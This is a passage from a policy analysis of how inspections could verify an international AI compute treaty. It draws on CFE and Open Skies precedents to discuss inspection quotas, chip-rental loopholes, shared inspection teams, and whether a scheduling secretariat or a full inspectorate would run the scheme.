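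Copying that rule exactly would create a loophole. Suppose companies from A own ten of the twenty data centres in the small states. If those ten count as A's, A has 70 sites and must accept ten inspections, with the fraction rounded down. The ten host states now have no sites of their own and owe no ordinary inspections, so the total falls from 43 to 34. CFE also capped the inspections in each country at 15 per cent of the sites there. In a country with one site, that rounds down to zero, so inspectors might never visit the ten data centres. An AI treaty would need to set a minimum number of inspections for each country, whoever owned the sites.

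Ownership is also a weaker guide to who uses chips than to who uses tanks. An army normally commands the tanks it owns, but a data centre's owner may rent its chips to a foreign customer and know little about what they compute. For one site in the United Arab Emirates, Epoch AI lists the Emirati company G42 as the owner of the chips and the American company OpenAI as the user. Epoch AI adds that these rental arrangements are often secret.

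Another CFE rule fits this case better. The Protocol on Inspection, on the FAS website, covers buildings that one state uses on another's territory by agreement. Inspectors could enter only if the escort team included a representative of the state using the building. Under a similar rule, the Emirates would let the inspectors in and an American official would protect OpenAI's secrets. The AI treaty would need a deadline for sending that official, or the United States could prevent an inspection by sending nobody.

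### States without a bloc or enough inspectors

CFE left each group to divide the right to inspect among its members. Brazil, India or Kenya would have no obvious group in an AI treaty, and sorting thirty states into an American and a Chinese camp would give both powers influence over who inspected them. A single list of all the states would avoid this. Under the mixed rule, the 28 other states could take turns making the 15 visits to A and B that are left for them, and a government that did not want its turn could transfer it.

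The timetable should not need every state's consent each year. Open Skies had that requirement, and the dispute between Georgia and Russia showed that one disagreement could stop every flight. The parties could instead agree on the rotation once, in the treaty, and have it apply automatically unless they all agreed to change it. A state that refused a particular visitor would then block only that visit rather than all 43.

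As under CFE, a small state could still arrange for an ally to carry out the one inspection it has to accept. Drawing the inspecting state at random would help, but if ten of the other 29 states were close allies of the host, one of them would still be drawn about a third of the time.

Few of the 28 states could assemble nine people who understand AI hardware, but they could share teams. If each of the 15 teams going to A or B gave four places to guests, the 13 states with no visit of their own that year would get 60 places. NATO and the former Warsaw Pact states used joint teams in the same way from 1993. Remote inspection by video would save travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* classes it as relatively established and intrusive only while engineers set it up.

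The shortage of expertise would take longer to solve. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together. *AI needs trust*, a commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, suggests that Australia could provide verification. China might not regard Australia as neutral because it is an American ally, so small states would probably need help from more than one side.

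### A scheduling secretariat or a full inspectorate

Someone would have to keep the register, run the draw and make sure that two teams did not arrive on the same day. A small secretariat could do this without inspecting anything. NATO's committee scheduled visits and shared results for its members, and an OSCE office still keeps the records of the Balkan agreement. The difference between such an office and a full inspectorate would look roughly like this:

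| Task | Scheduling secretariat | Full inspectorate |
|---|---|---|
| Register of sites and chips | Collects the declarations and sends them to all states | Also checks them |
| Choice of sites and dates | Runs the draw and the timetable | The same |
| Visits | National teams | Its own staff |
| Cameras, seals and traffic recorders | States maintain them by agreement | Its own staff maintain them |
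| Judgement on compliance | Each government decides | Reports its findings, and governments decide how to respond |

The inspectorate would need fewer people for the visits than separate national teams would. If an inspection takes five working days including travel, one team of nine could make all 43 in 215 days. Thirty states with a team each would employ 270 people, most of whom would travel once or twice a year. The comparison changes if inspectors have to be present all the time, because keeping two people at each of 160 sites around the clock would require about 1,600 staff, or about five per post. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a scheme for auditing AI whose highest level combines short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring. The scheme's designers considered that level not yet technically or organisationally feasible.

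So cost is not a reason to choose a secretariat. Its advantages are that each government sees the evidence for itself and that it would be easier to set up. States could start with a register and a few national visits, and give the office more duties if that went well.

But a secretariat that only schedules visits would be too weak to verify limits on training. That depends on recorders that run all year, and somebody has to install them, repair them and compare their data with the register. If thirty governments each did this for the sites they visited, no one would be responsible for a recorder that failed between visits. Daley imagines a "jointly governed technical secretariat" that would receive records of chip use, compare them with inventories and ask for access when something looked wrong. He is thinking of an agreement between the United States and China, but he notes that a real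 one would need cooperation from other states that host chips and cloud services.

Such an office could also be a compromise for thirty states. Its engineers would look after the equipment, while national teams would make the quota visits and check both the engineers' work and the host's. The more equipment the office ran, the more it would resemble an inspectorate, and the more A and B would care about who appointed its staff. If A refused a visit, the office could inform the other 29 governments the same day, but it could not make A admit the inspectors.
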